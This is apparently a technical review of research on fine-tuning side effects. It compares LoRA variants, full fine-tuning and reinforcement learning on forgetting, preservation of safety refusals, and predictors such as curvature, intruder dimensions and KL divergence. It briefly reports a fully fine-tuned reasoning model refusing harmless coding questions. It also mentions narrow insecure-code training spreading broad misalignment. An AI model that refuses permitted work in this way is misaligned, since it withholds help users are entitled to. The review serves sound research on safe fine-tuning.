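| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 71.7% | 66.7% | 36.5% |

Alpaca has no standard test of success, so these figures don't show whether SaLoRA learned as much as LoRA. A second experiment, on commonsense questions, allows that comparison. SaLoRA at rank 16 averaged 62.9% on the target tests with a harmful rate of 0.0%, while LoRA at rank 64 averaged 62.8% with a harmful rate of 8.5%. SaLoRA and PiSSA, both at rank 64, also had nearly equal accuracy (65.7% and 65.9%), but their harmful rates were 0.7% and 10.1%.

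This is good evidence that choosing the right directions can protect refusals when success on the target task is equal. The main weakness is that the requests used to build U and to test the model both came from AdvBench, so SaLoRA may protect refusals less well on requests that look different.

### What happened when others re-tested Safe LoRA

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (June 2026) criticized the experiments behind Safe LoRA and SaLoRA in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. The two papers' experiments differ in the layers adapted, the ranks, learning rates and training lengths, and the questions and judges used to measure harm, so their results can't be compared.

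They re-tested only Safe LoRA, on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. They fixed the learning rate at 0.0002, varied the rank, the adapted layers and the number of epochs, and kept the most accurate checkpoint for each method. Safe LoRA had a lower harmful rate than LoRA in 11 of the 16 cases, but it was also less accurate in 11. In seven cases the two methods' accuracies were within one point of each other:

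| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | Safe LoRA: accuracy | Safe LoRA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science choices | 85.6% | 6.5% | 85.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, science choices | 91.0% | 35.8% | 91.8% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, true or false | 87.3% | 17.1% | 86.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true or false | 90.8% | 7.8% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
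| Qwen3-4B, true or false | 90.1% | 5.2% | 89.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, true or false | 91.3% | 7.1% | 90.9% | 8.2% |

Safe LoRA is safer in three rows, about equal in two and worse in two. Its largest gain is doubtful. Training on multiple-choice science questions taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often answered harmful requests the same way. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so some of Safe LoRA's apparent safety gain on that task comes from making the answers coherent again.

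The apparent effect of fine-tuning itself also depended on the test. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Rates of harmful responses generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, so the one-epoch Alpaca runs in the SaLoRA paper may have ended when the models were near their least safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues didn't try lower learning rates, so it is unclear whether plain LoRA with a lower rate would have been as safe as Safe LoRA.

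### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

Conversely, when developers train a model that already reasons well to refuse harmful requests, its scores in maths, science and coding tend to fall. Some researchers call this effect the *safety tax*.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained 7B and 14B reasoning models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on harmful requests paired with short refusals. They measured safety as the share of safe answers to 310 harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made both models much safer but reduced their reasoning scores. Rank-4 LoRA, applied only to the feed-forward layers, did better:

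- At 7B, the best LoRA checkpoints matched or slightly beat the original model on competition maths and two coding tests, and fell slightly behind on science. Their safety score was about three percentage points below that of full fine-tuning.
- At 14B, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and lost a little reasoning accuracy.

The 14B comparison is the stronger one because the two methods had similar success on the target task. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both, and full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA. They evaluated every epoch, which partly shows whether stopping earlier would have helped, but they didn't test full fine-tuning at a lower rate.

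The lost points also don't all reflect lost ability, because the fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer coding questions. In an earlier evaluation, a fully fine-tuned model scored well on coding, but each of its answers had been started for it with a sentence introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that this opening forced the model to write code and explains the high score. If so, full fine-tuning made the model refuse harmless questions but left much of its coding skill intact.

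#### Rank and layers

Reasoning scores at 14B fell as the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, although the difference between ranks 1 and 8 was very small. Safety also fell noticeably between ranks 4 and 64. The scale factor may explain the loss of safety, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept α at 16, which reduces the multiplier α/r from 4 at rank 4 to 0.25 at rank 64. A smaller multiplier wouldn't explain why reasoning also got worse, so rank may have its own effect.

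The results also depended on which weights were updated. Each feed-forward layer in these models has three matrices, and a rank-one update to the "up" matrix alone worked about as well as changing all three. Changing only the "down" matrix was clearly worse. Restricting the "up" updates to layers 17–32 of the model's 48 gave nearly the same results as using every layer, while restricting them to early or late layers gave a worse trade-off. Updating the attention layers as well made no clear difference.

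#### Why low rank might help

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusing is a simple behaviour that needs few directions, whereas reasoning uses many. They prove a version of this for a single matrix that already solves an old task and has to learn a new one. The new task's inputs lie in directions that the old task doesn't use, apart from a little noise. The correct answers don't depend on this noise, but the old solution responds to it, so full fine-tuning eventually erases the old solution.

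LoRA's rank limits how much of the old task it can erase. The update uses its rank on the new task first, and each remaining unit of rank removes one of the old task's strongest components. For example, say the old task has 100 equally strong components, the new task needs one component, and the LoRA rank is 4. The three remaining units remove three of the 100 old components, so the loss on the old task is about 3% of what full fine-tuning would cause.

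But the theorem assumes that full fine-tuning runs until it converges, and in this model it erases the old solution very slowly. Learning speed in each direction is proportional to the square of the input's size in that direction. If the noise is 1% as large as the signal, the matrix learns the new task 10,000 times as fast as it forgets the old one. By the time the error in the new solution has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the old solution has shrunk by only 0.05%. Stopping at that point would protect the old task even with no limit on the update's rank.

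The theory also predicts that LoRA helps less when the old ability is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by adding refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. This fits the prediction, but the model was also much smaller, so the complexity of the old ability may not be the reason.

### When the intended change doesn't take

A method that preserves a model's behaviour may also preserve behaviour the trainer wants to remove. In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues collected toxic or stereotyped completions from Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B, had another model write harmless alternatives, and fine-tuned both models on the alternatives. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic completions, while LoRA at low ranks left most of them. The KL divergence from the original model rose with rank.

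The training here was meant to change toxicity, so LoRA's smaller change was a failure to learn. The training was also very light, with one pass through the data, a learning rate of 0.00005 and 256 examples in each step. That learning rate is low for LoRA, so more training might have closed the gap at the same rank.

Das and colleagues also report larger accuracy gaps between groups at low rank. In one setting with GPT-2 on film reviews, where the groups were positive and negative reviews, the gap was 14.5 points at rank 2, 10.3 at rank 64 and 11.2 with full fine-tuning. This gap measures how unevenly the model learned the two classes, so it is only weak evidence about fairness between people.

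In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the fairness of LoRA and full fine-tuning across demographic groups, and made sure that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on each task. They trained two language models and two image models on tasks including hate-speech detection, face classification and translation. Neither method was consistently less fair, and rank made little difference once it was high enough for the model to learn the task. In face classification, LoRA was less fair than full fine-tuning with a small image model, but the gap disappeared with a stronger one. When the translation data contained gender stereotypes, Llama-2 learned fewer with LoRA, while Mistral learned about as many with either method.

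Some of their attempts to measure bias failed because the models favored one answer regardless of the question. They asked fine-tuned Llama-2 models yes-or-no questions about the gender of 50,000 reviewers. The fully fine-tuned model said yes more than 99% of the time, and the LoRA model said no 99% of the time. Rewording the questions so that the opposite answer was correct didn't change these preferences. A researcher who relied on this test could have mistaken them for a huge difference in gender bias.

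### A better-aimed change or a smaller one?

For toxicity, the evidence suggests that low-rank LoRA kept the old behaviour because it had learned too little and so changed the model less. The fairness gap also mostly vanished when Ding and colleagues matched performance. For refusals, SaLoRA's results at equal accuracy suggest that the benefit comes from better-chosen update directions rather than a smaller change, but SaLoRA uses safety data to choose those directions. Plain LoRA has the same limit on rank and lost refusals easily.

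LoRA's effect on reasoning is harder to judge. It damaged reasoning less than full fine-tuning did at similar safety, so its update was more specific to safety than the one full fine-tuning made at that learning rate. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have done as well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried to make the LoRA update more specific by removing the part that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This lowered safety, which they restored by scaling up the rest of the update by at most 25%. The resulting model did slightly better than plain LoRA on maths and science, but its coding results were inconsistent, so avoiding the strongest directions added little to LoRA's benefit.

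## Can the size, rank or direction of a weight change explain its side effects?

Fine-tuning methods limit an update's rank, size or direction, and it isn't clear from the results so far which of these limits protects a model from side effects. A standard approximation for forgetting makes the three easier to compare.

Write θ for all the model's weights in one long list, Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L for the loss on some old behaviour, such as predicting ordinary text. If the change is small,

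L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ.

The gradient g is the slope of L at the starting weights. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives, which describe how fast the slope changes. If earlier training brought L close to a minimum, g is close to zero and the middle term disappears. The rise in loss is then about

½ΔθᵀHΔθ = ½(h₁c₁² + h₂c₂² + …).

Each c is the distance moved along one of the Hessian's perpendicular directions, and each h is the *curvature* in that direction.

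Liu and colleagues turn this into a formula for a single layer:

1. On one old example, the gradient for W is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output.
2. Near a minimum, these gradients average to about zero, but their squares don't. The average of their products, known as the Fisher matrix, approximates the Hessian. The rise in loss is therefore about half the average of (δ·ΔWx)².
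3. If the loss is about equally sensitive to every output, this is proportional to half the average of ‖ΔWx‖².

The last expression is the disturbance that ROME minimizes when it writes a fact. There too, a slightly larger update could do less damage than a smaller one.

Neither the rank of ΔW nor its plain norm appears in the estimate. Suppose a layer has 4096 inputs, and the old data have a mean square of 4 along one input direction and 0.01 along each of the others. Take three updates, each with a Frobenius norm of 0.1. A rank-one update along the direction with a mean square of 4 has an estimated damage of ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. For a rank-one update along any other direction, the estimate is 0.00005. For a full-rank update spread evenly over all 4096 directions, it is 0.000055. The full-rank update's norm would have to be 19 times as large to do as much damage as the first update.

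Size still sets limits. The rise in loss must lie between ½h_min‖Δθ‖² and ½h_max‖Δθ‖², but in this example those limits are 400 times apart.

Restricting the update also can't improve the best available trade-off, because full fine-tuning can reach every update that a restricted method can. A restriction can help only by steering training towards a less damaging update than full fine-tuning would have found. This is possible because ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new task without taking H into account.

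### Where the approximation breaks down

The first assumption is that the change is small. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained Mistral-7B on maths with rank-256 LoRA and then doubled the finished update. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text. It was about 5 for the original model, 9.7 with the update and 9,092 with the doubled update. Under this assumption, doubling the update should quadruple the rise in loss, giving a perplexity of about 70.

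The second assumption, a gradient near zero, fails when the last stage of training wasn't minimizing the loss being measured. A chat model, for example, is no longer at a minimum for predicting web pages. The term g·Δθ then matters, and it dominates for a small enough update, because halving the update halves this term but quarters the quadratic one. It can also be negative, so side effects can be improvements.

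The single-layer formula also ignores interactions between layers. It estimates a loss, whereas many studies report benchmark scores, which can stay flat while the loss rises and then drop suddenly.

### Testing curvature directly

If curvature matters, a penalty on moving the sensitive weights should work better than an equal penalty on all of them. Sliwa and colleagues compared the two while training Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems with rank-16 LoRA. They tuned each penalty once to favour retention and once to favour learning, and averaged three runs:

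| Penalty | Old tasks | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Equal, favouring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| By curvature, favouring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Equal, favouring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| By curvature, favouring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |

At the retention settings, the curvature penalty preserved nearly as much old ability as an equal penalty on every weight, and it reduced maths performance much less. At the learning settings, the two penalties performed almost the same. Because only the weighting differed, this is good evidence that direction matters when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, penalizing every weight equally seems to be enough.

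Sliwa and colleagues measured curvature on the same three benchmarks they used to measure retention, which made the test favourable. Forgetting still fell on all three when they measured curvature on only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge. More detailed curvature estimates, which included interactions between weights, didn't improve the results.

### Low rank

The second-order estimate gives no general reason to expect less forgetting under LoRA than under full fine-tuning at equal target success, or less at lower ranks. The claim that low rank limits damage predicts both, but rank limits only the number of terms in the sum, not their size. Capping the rank at r and the spectral norm (the largest singular value) at σ would limit the damage to ½h_max·r·σ², but LoRA caps only the rank.

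The comparisons agree with the estimate. In Liu and colleagues' frontiers, full fine-tuning does better than LoRA on maths, and higher LoRA ranks do better than lower ones. In four comparisons in *Least but not Last*, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached accuracies within half a point of each other, and LoRA's forgetting score was 0.4 to 1.3 higher each time. Even these are imperfect tests of rank, because switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA also changes the starting point, the learning rate and the way each step affects the weights. The main contrary result is LoRA's large lead on programming questions in Biderman and colleagues' experiments.

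### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for traces of LoRA in fine-tuned weight matrices. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an *intruder dimension* if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Such a vector can exist even though the original singular vectors span the whole space. In 4096 dimensions, for example, a vector with equal components along all the original singular vectors has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

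Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA models usually had intruders, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. In models trained on maths, the intruders disappeared at rank 2048, where LoRA behaves much like full fine-tuning. Training only B, with A fixed and all its singular values equal, also greatly reduced the number of intruders, so multiplying two trained factors seems to help create them.

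#### When an intruder appears

A weak new direction only tilts the existing singular vectors a little. Above a critical strength, a separate singular vector appears close to it. Xie and Alanwar calculate this critical strength, θ̄, for each layer from the singular values of W₀. The finished update, ΔW, should produce an intruder when scaled by more than

s* = θ̄/σ₁(ΔW),

where σ₁ is its largest singular value. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold on 82% of 9,840 layer scans. Simply giving every layer in a model the median measured threshold would have done as well, at 83%, although that requires measuring the thresholds first. More impressively, given one layer with intruders and one without, the formula ranked them correctly 89% of the time.

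It also explains why full fine-tuning has no intruders. In Xie and Alanwar's fully fine-tuned models, the update was spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. Its strongest new direction reached a median of 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

#### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Models with more intruder dimensions tend to forget more. Shuttleworth and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the two across learning rates and epochs for RoBERTa on one task, and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. But higher learning rates and longer training also make the whole update larger, so the update's size could explain the correlation.

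They therefore intervened as well. In each matrix, they took the strongest intruder, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and kept only a share λ of it:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

The table gives the relative changes in target accuracy and in forgetting for Llama-2-7B:

| Training data and LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, rank 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
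| Maths, rank 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Programming, rank 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Programming, rank 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting under LoRA, and the model often performs well without them at full strength. It is less clear whether they cause more forgetting than other parts of the update of the same size. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down an original singular vector of similar strength, which made forgetting worse. But that damages what the model learned in pretraining, whereas scaling down an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning. A better control would remove an equally large part of ΔW that isn't an intruder, or shrink all of ΔW. By the second-order estimate, shrinking the whole update by 18% would also remove a third of the forgetting, and Huang and colleagues found that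 moderate shrinking often preserves much of the target skill.

Li and colleagues reduced forgetting most when they restored the strongest third of each matrix's components. A strong intruder would fall in that third, so that experiment and this one may have undone some of the same damage.

Xie and Alanwar came closer to the right control by matching the size of the change. They amplified a trained update either only in the layers they predicted to be past the threshold or only in the other layers, adding the same total Frobenius norm each time. On Mistral, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. The Mistral result is strong evidence against size alone as an explanation, but the gap was far smaller on Qwen, where perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69, and on Llama, where the ratio was about 1.5. The two groups of layers may also differ in curvature, which the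 experiment didn't control for.

Xie and Alanwar then used the thresholds to set a separate LoRA scale for each layer. On Mistral, this reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 with no loss in maths accuracy. Using the same smaller scale for all layers worked about as well, and halving the learning rate worked better, with a rise of 1.12 and similar maths accuracy. A trainer can use the calculation as a warning that the usual settings are too strong for a particular model, but this experiment gives little reason to set a separate scale for each layer.

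#### How LoRA can have intruders and still forget less

In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments on single tasks, LoRA produced the intruders, but full fine-tuning caused more forgetting. The second-order estimate helps explain this, because forgetting adds up over every direction, and an intruder is only one of them. Suppose LoRA moves one direction with a curvature of 4 by 0.1, which adds 0.02 to the estimated forgetting. Full fine-tuning might move 400 directions with a curvature of 1.5 by 0.01 each. None of them would stand out as an intruder, but together they would add 0.03.

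The number of intruders is also a poor measure of their effect. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a moderate number of intruders can account for much of a layer's update, while many can account for little of it.

### Angles between tasks

Another explanation, meant for models that learn several tasks in turn, is that a step that helps the new task should not affect the old task if the two tasks' gradients are perpendicular. In the second-order estimate, perpendicular gradients make the first-order term zero, but that term is already near zero once the model has learned the old task. Perpendicularity protects against the second-order damage only if the update is perpendicular to each old example's gradient, which makes δ·ΔWx zero for every old example.

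Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, measured the smallest angle φ between the directions used by two tasks' gradients and fitted

forgetting = a·sin²φ + b.

If perpendicular tasks interfere less, a should be negative. In synthetic tasks with controlled angles, the fit was close (correlation 0.994), but a was +1.93, so forgetting increased as the angle between tasks grew. Steele suggests that more distant tasks were also easier to forget. The accompanying proof doesn't explain the sign, because it derives a term proportional to cos φ, which falls as the angle grows, and then replaces it with one proportional to sin²φ, which rises.

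The results on real tasks were inconclusive. Steele split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes each and trained an image model on them in sequence. The correlation between sin²φ and forgetting was −0.51 across pairs of tasks, but +0.53 when analysed layer by layer. There were no more than ten pairs, so either figure could easily be due to chance.

Steele also tried O-LoRA, which discourages each new task's LoRA directions from overlapping with those of earlier tasks. At rank 8, average forgetting over five runs was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% with plain LoRA, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.73). Steele concludes that orthogonal methods add little when tasks are already far apart. But O-LoRA hardly changed the angle between tasks, which averaged about 61 degrees (1.06 radians) instead of 60 (1.05 radians), so the experiment can't show what would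 happen if the tasks really were perpendicular.

A curvature penalty, elastic weight consolidation, looked better in the same experiment. Adding it to LoRA reduced forgetting to 9.0% and raised final accuracy from 86.0% to 90.3%. However, plain LoRA at rank 4 did about as well, with 8.6% forgetting and 90.2% accuracy, so this is also weak evidence that curvature matters.

### Preserving singular values and the angles between neurons

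The case for orthogonal fine-tuning predicts that a method will forget less if it preserves a matrix's singular values and the angles between its rows. A common summary of those angles is *hyperspherical energy*,

E(W) = sum over all pairs i ≠ j of 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖,

where ŵᵢ is row i scaled to length 1. The energy is high when many rows point in nearly the same direction.

Li and colleagues found that hyperspherical energy can't distinguish the methods in practice. At the largest update sizes, all six methods changed it by less than 0.01% on average, including those with no orthogonality constraint. On Llama, PiSSA changed it less than LoRA did but caused more forgetting, though this is only a correlation. They also intervened on the singular values, restoring the original ones after training. This barely changed target scores, so learning the task doesn't seem to depend on changing the singular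 values.

A small example shows why preserving a weight matrix's singular values and the angles between its rows need not protect old behaviour. Let W₀ = diag(10, 1), and suppose that the old inputs are equally large in both directions. Rotating the inputs by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, preserves both quantities exactly, yet the second-order estimate of the damage is about 0.5. Making every weight 1% larger changes both singular values, but the estimate is only 0.005. The estimate is higher for the rotation because it moves the outputs on old inputs further.

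### Matching the pretraining optimizer

The last explanation starts from the second-order estimate. Liu and colleagues argue that the pretraining optimizer shapes the layer's inputs, x, and that an update from the same optimizer suits those inputs best. They measure the size of an update, ΔW, by the most it can stretch an input, which depends on the norms used for inputs and outputs. For Adam, the input norm is the sum of absolute values and the output norm is the largest absolute value, so the size of ΔW is its largest absolute entry. For Muon, both norms are Euclidean length, so the size of ΔW is its spectral norm.

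The argument then has four steps:

1. For any choice of input norm, ‖ΔWx‖ is at most ‖ΔW‖ times ‖x‖. Liu and colleagues assume that the two sides are about equal for the choice that gives the tightest limit.
2. They assume that pretraining keeps x small in the pretraining optimizer's own input norm, so that norm gives the tightest limit.
3. Fine-tuning starts with x already fixed by the pretrained model. The update that forgets least is therefore the smallest one, in that norm, that improves the new task by the required amount.
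4. For a small update, the improvement is −⟨G, ΔW⟩, where G is the new task's gradient. An optimizer with the same norm looks for the largest improvement from an update of a given size. This is equivalent to finding the smallest update that gives a required improvement, so it finds the update described in step 3.

The theory therefore predicts that a model should forget least when it is fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. Liu and colleagues tested this by pretraining one copy of GPT-2 with AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuning each copy with both optimizers on instructions, maths and code, sweeping the learning rate each time. The matching optimizer gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. The better optimizer depended on which one was used in pretraining, so the advantage can't come from one optimizer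 causing less forgetting in general.

The theory is less secure than the experiment because it treats fine-tuning as a single step and ignores constant factors, which could be larger than the differences seen in practice. It also covers only one direction of the swap, Adam's advantage on a model pretrained with Adam. The theorem compares the matching optimizer with others whose output norm lies between the sum of absolute values and ordinary length. Muon's output norm is in this range but Adam's isn't, so the theorem doesn't cover Muon's advantage on a model pretrained with Muon.

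The experiment also does not isolate the proposed cause, because changing the optimizer changed other properties of the pretrained model as well as how sparse the inputs were. The GPT-2 models were small, and there was no larger model pretrained with Muon to compare.

Liu and colleagues also remark, outside the theorem, that LoRA generally can't produce the best update for inputs shaped by Adam or Muon. This fits their maths results but doesn't explain why LoRA did so well on programming questions.

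### What survives, and why new tendencies are harder

Curvature-weighted update size is the best-supported explanation of forgetting. Matching the optimizer also has good experimental support on a small model, and intruder dimensions explain part of LoRA's forgetting. Low rank, unweighted update size and preserved singular values are poor predictors on their own, and the theory about angles hasn't been tested properly. The obvious next step is to measure the average of (δ·ΔWx)² on old data for LoRA, OFT and full fine-tuning when all three perform equally well on the target task. If curvature explains the differences between the methods, those with higher averages should forget more.

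None of this explains why narrow training can give a model a broad new tendency. All the experiments above measured lost abilities, using the average loss on old text or average scores on old tasks. A model can become harmful on a rare kind of question while these averages barely change. If one old prompt in 10,000 is of that kind and the loss on it rises by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.0002.

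The assumption of a near-zero gradient also fails for a new tendency. Let b be the log-odds that the model gives a harmful answer to some question. Pretraining didn't minimize b, so its gradient needn't be close to zero, and a small update Δθ changes b by about ∇b·Δθ. This change depends on how far the update moves the weights in the direction of ∇b, not on curvature. A small low-rank update that points that way could therefore make a model more harmful than a large full-rank one that doesn't.

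That would fit Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code, where LoRA spread misalignment further than full fine-tuning and the lowest rank spread it furthest. Their explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity for a separate solution and so reuses an existing persona, which would explain why the update points that way. But Nadaf removed persona directions from the weight gradients during training, and misalignment hardly changed. If a harmful direction in weight space exists, it probably involves several layers acting together, and the measures above would not detect it because they treat each matrix separately.

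## Does the change in a model's outputs predict side effects better?

A model's outputs combine the effects of every layer, so measuring how much they change avoids judging each matrix separately. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) proposes measuring this change as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the *new* task, and reports that it predicts forgetting under both SFT and reinforcement learning.

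On text that the original model writes, the average rise in loss after fine-tuning is exactly KL(original ‖ fine-tuned). A link between forgetting and KL on old prompts is therefore nearly a tautology. A link between forgetting and KL on maths prompts is more surprising, because nothing guarantees that this KL will predict changes in the model's answer to an unrelated question, such as one about soup.

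### The experiments behind RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use (calling the right software functions). They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward for success only, with no KL penalty. To measure retention, they tested the language model on six general tests and OpenVLA on opening and closing drawers.

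For each method, they varied settings such as the learning rate and batch size, kept the models within two points of the best trade-off, and fitted a frontier to them. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on other tasks. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but forgot much more, especially in maths, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on other tasks. On chemistry, the trade-off under SFT was no better at 7 or 14 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

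To repeat the comparison hundreds of times, they built a much smaller test. They first trained a three-layer network to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so the digit task has many equally good solutions. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

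One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another split the even digits at random between 0 and 4, and the odd ones between 1 and 5. Reinforcement learning accepted any label of the right parity. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints. When plotted against KL, forgetting followed the same curve for all of them. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains:

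| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL on the new task, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activations, L1 and L2 distance | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 distance weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
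| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |

The Fisher-weighted distance, a form of the curvature estimate, predicted side effects no better here than the plain spectral norm. This is evidence against the curvature estimate, but perhaps only weak evidence. The learning rates differed by a factor of more than 300, so many of the updates may have been too large for a second-order estimate to be accurate.

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the labels directly. They calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution with the lowest KL from the original network, which is the original network's distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest rescaled. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. These runs are better evidence than the correlation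 because only the labels changed.

In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation. The paper attributes the remainder to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. If we sample from the model and keep only the correct answers, the proportions become 80% and 20%. With the new model first, the KL divergence from the original is

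0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose a teacher always gives the second answer. A model that imitates the teacher perfectly has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Both models are always right, but the second has a much larger divergence.

No perfectly accurate model can get below 0.69. If q is any distribution over the correct answers, π₀ the original model and π₀⁺ the original model restricted to its correct answers, then

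KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀⁺) + ln(1/0.5),

where 0.5 is the original chance of a correct answer. The last term is fixed, and the first is zero only if q keeps the original proportions. For the imitator, the first term is ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as repeatedly filtering the model's current answers and moving the model towards those that remain. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process leads to the model that has the lowest KL(π‖π₀) of all perfectly accurate models. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

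Training may not preserve the original proportions either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified model that keeps them only if training includes a KL penalty, however small. Without one, the model settles on whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. In the example, it would always give the first answer, with a divergence of ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92, which is above the minimum but far below the imitator's 2.30.

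#### The theorem and the predictor use different directions

The theorem is about minimizing the KL divergence with the fine-tuned model as the first argument, but the best predictor of forgetting is the KL divergence with the original model first. With the original model first, the divergence is infinite for any perfectly accurate model in this example.

If each model keeps a 1% chance of every answer it has otherwise stopped giving, the divergence is finite, at 1.61 for the reweighted model and 3.20 for the imitator. The wrong answer contributes 1.96 to both, which can exceed the reweighted model's total because other terms can be negative. Much of what the predictor measures is therefore the intended change, correcting the model's mistake.

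The mismatch is a minor problem. At any fixed chance of a wrong answer, KL divergence is lowest in both directions when the correct answers keep their original proportions. The two R² values in the small network were also close, at 0.96 and 0.93.

#### Is it the model's own answers?

Reinforcement learning might keep a model's outputs close to the original model's because it trains on the model's own answers or because it makes bad answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that lowered the probability of wrong answers written by another model behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore came from using the model's own answers.

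This still doesn't explain how imitating a correct answer on one task damages another. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simple classifier. Each of the classifier's two answers has several wordings, just as "4" and "four" express the same number. The classifier scores each wording from the features of the prompt and outputs the highest-scoring one.

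The teacher always gives the correct answer but uses certain wordings more often than others, and this skew is stronger for one answer than for the other. SFT raises the scores of the wordings the teacher uses most. Because prompts share features, the score of such a wording can also rise on old prompts where it expresses the wrong answer, and overtake the score of the right one. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct wording equally and keeps perfect accuracy on both tasks. The proof assumes exact gradients, a starting model with no preference among wordings, and a limited amount of SFT.

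### Forward and reverse KL

Another theory compares the model with a *target* distribution, π\*, instead of with the original model. SFT minimizes the forward divergence, KL(π\*‖π), while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π\*). Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target, so one might expect SFT to forget less.

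*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bell curves representing old and new behaviour. When the model was a single curve, training with forward KL caused slightly less forgetting than training with reverse KL. By the time the overlap with the new behaviour had risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, forward KL caused more forgetting. It reduced the old overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL left the old curve largely intact. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far enough away.

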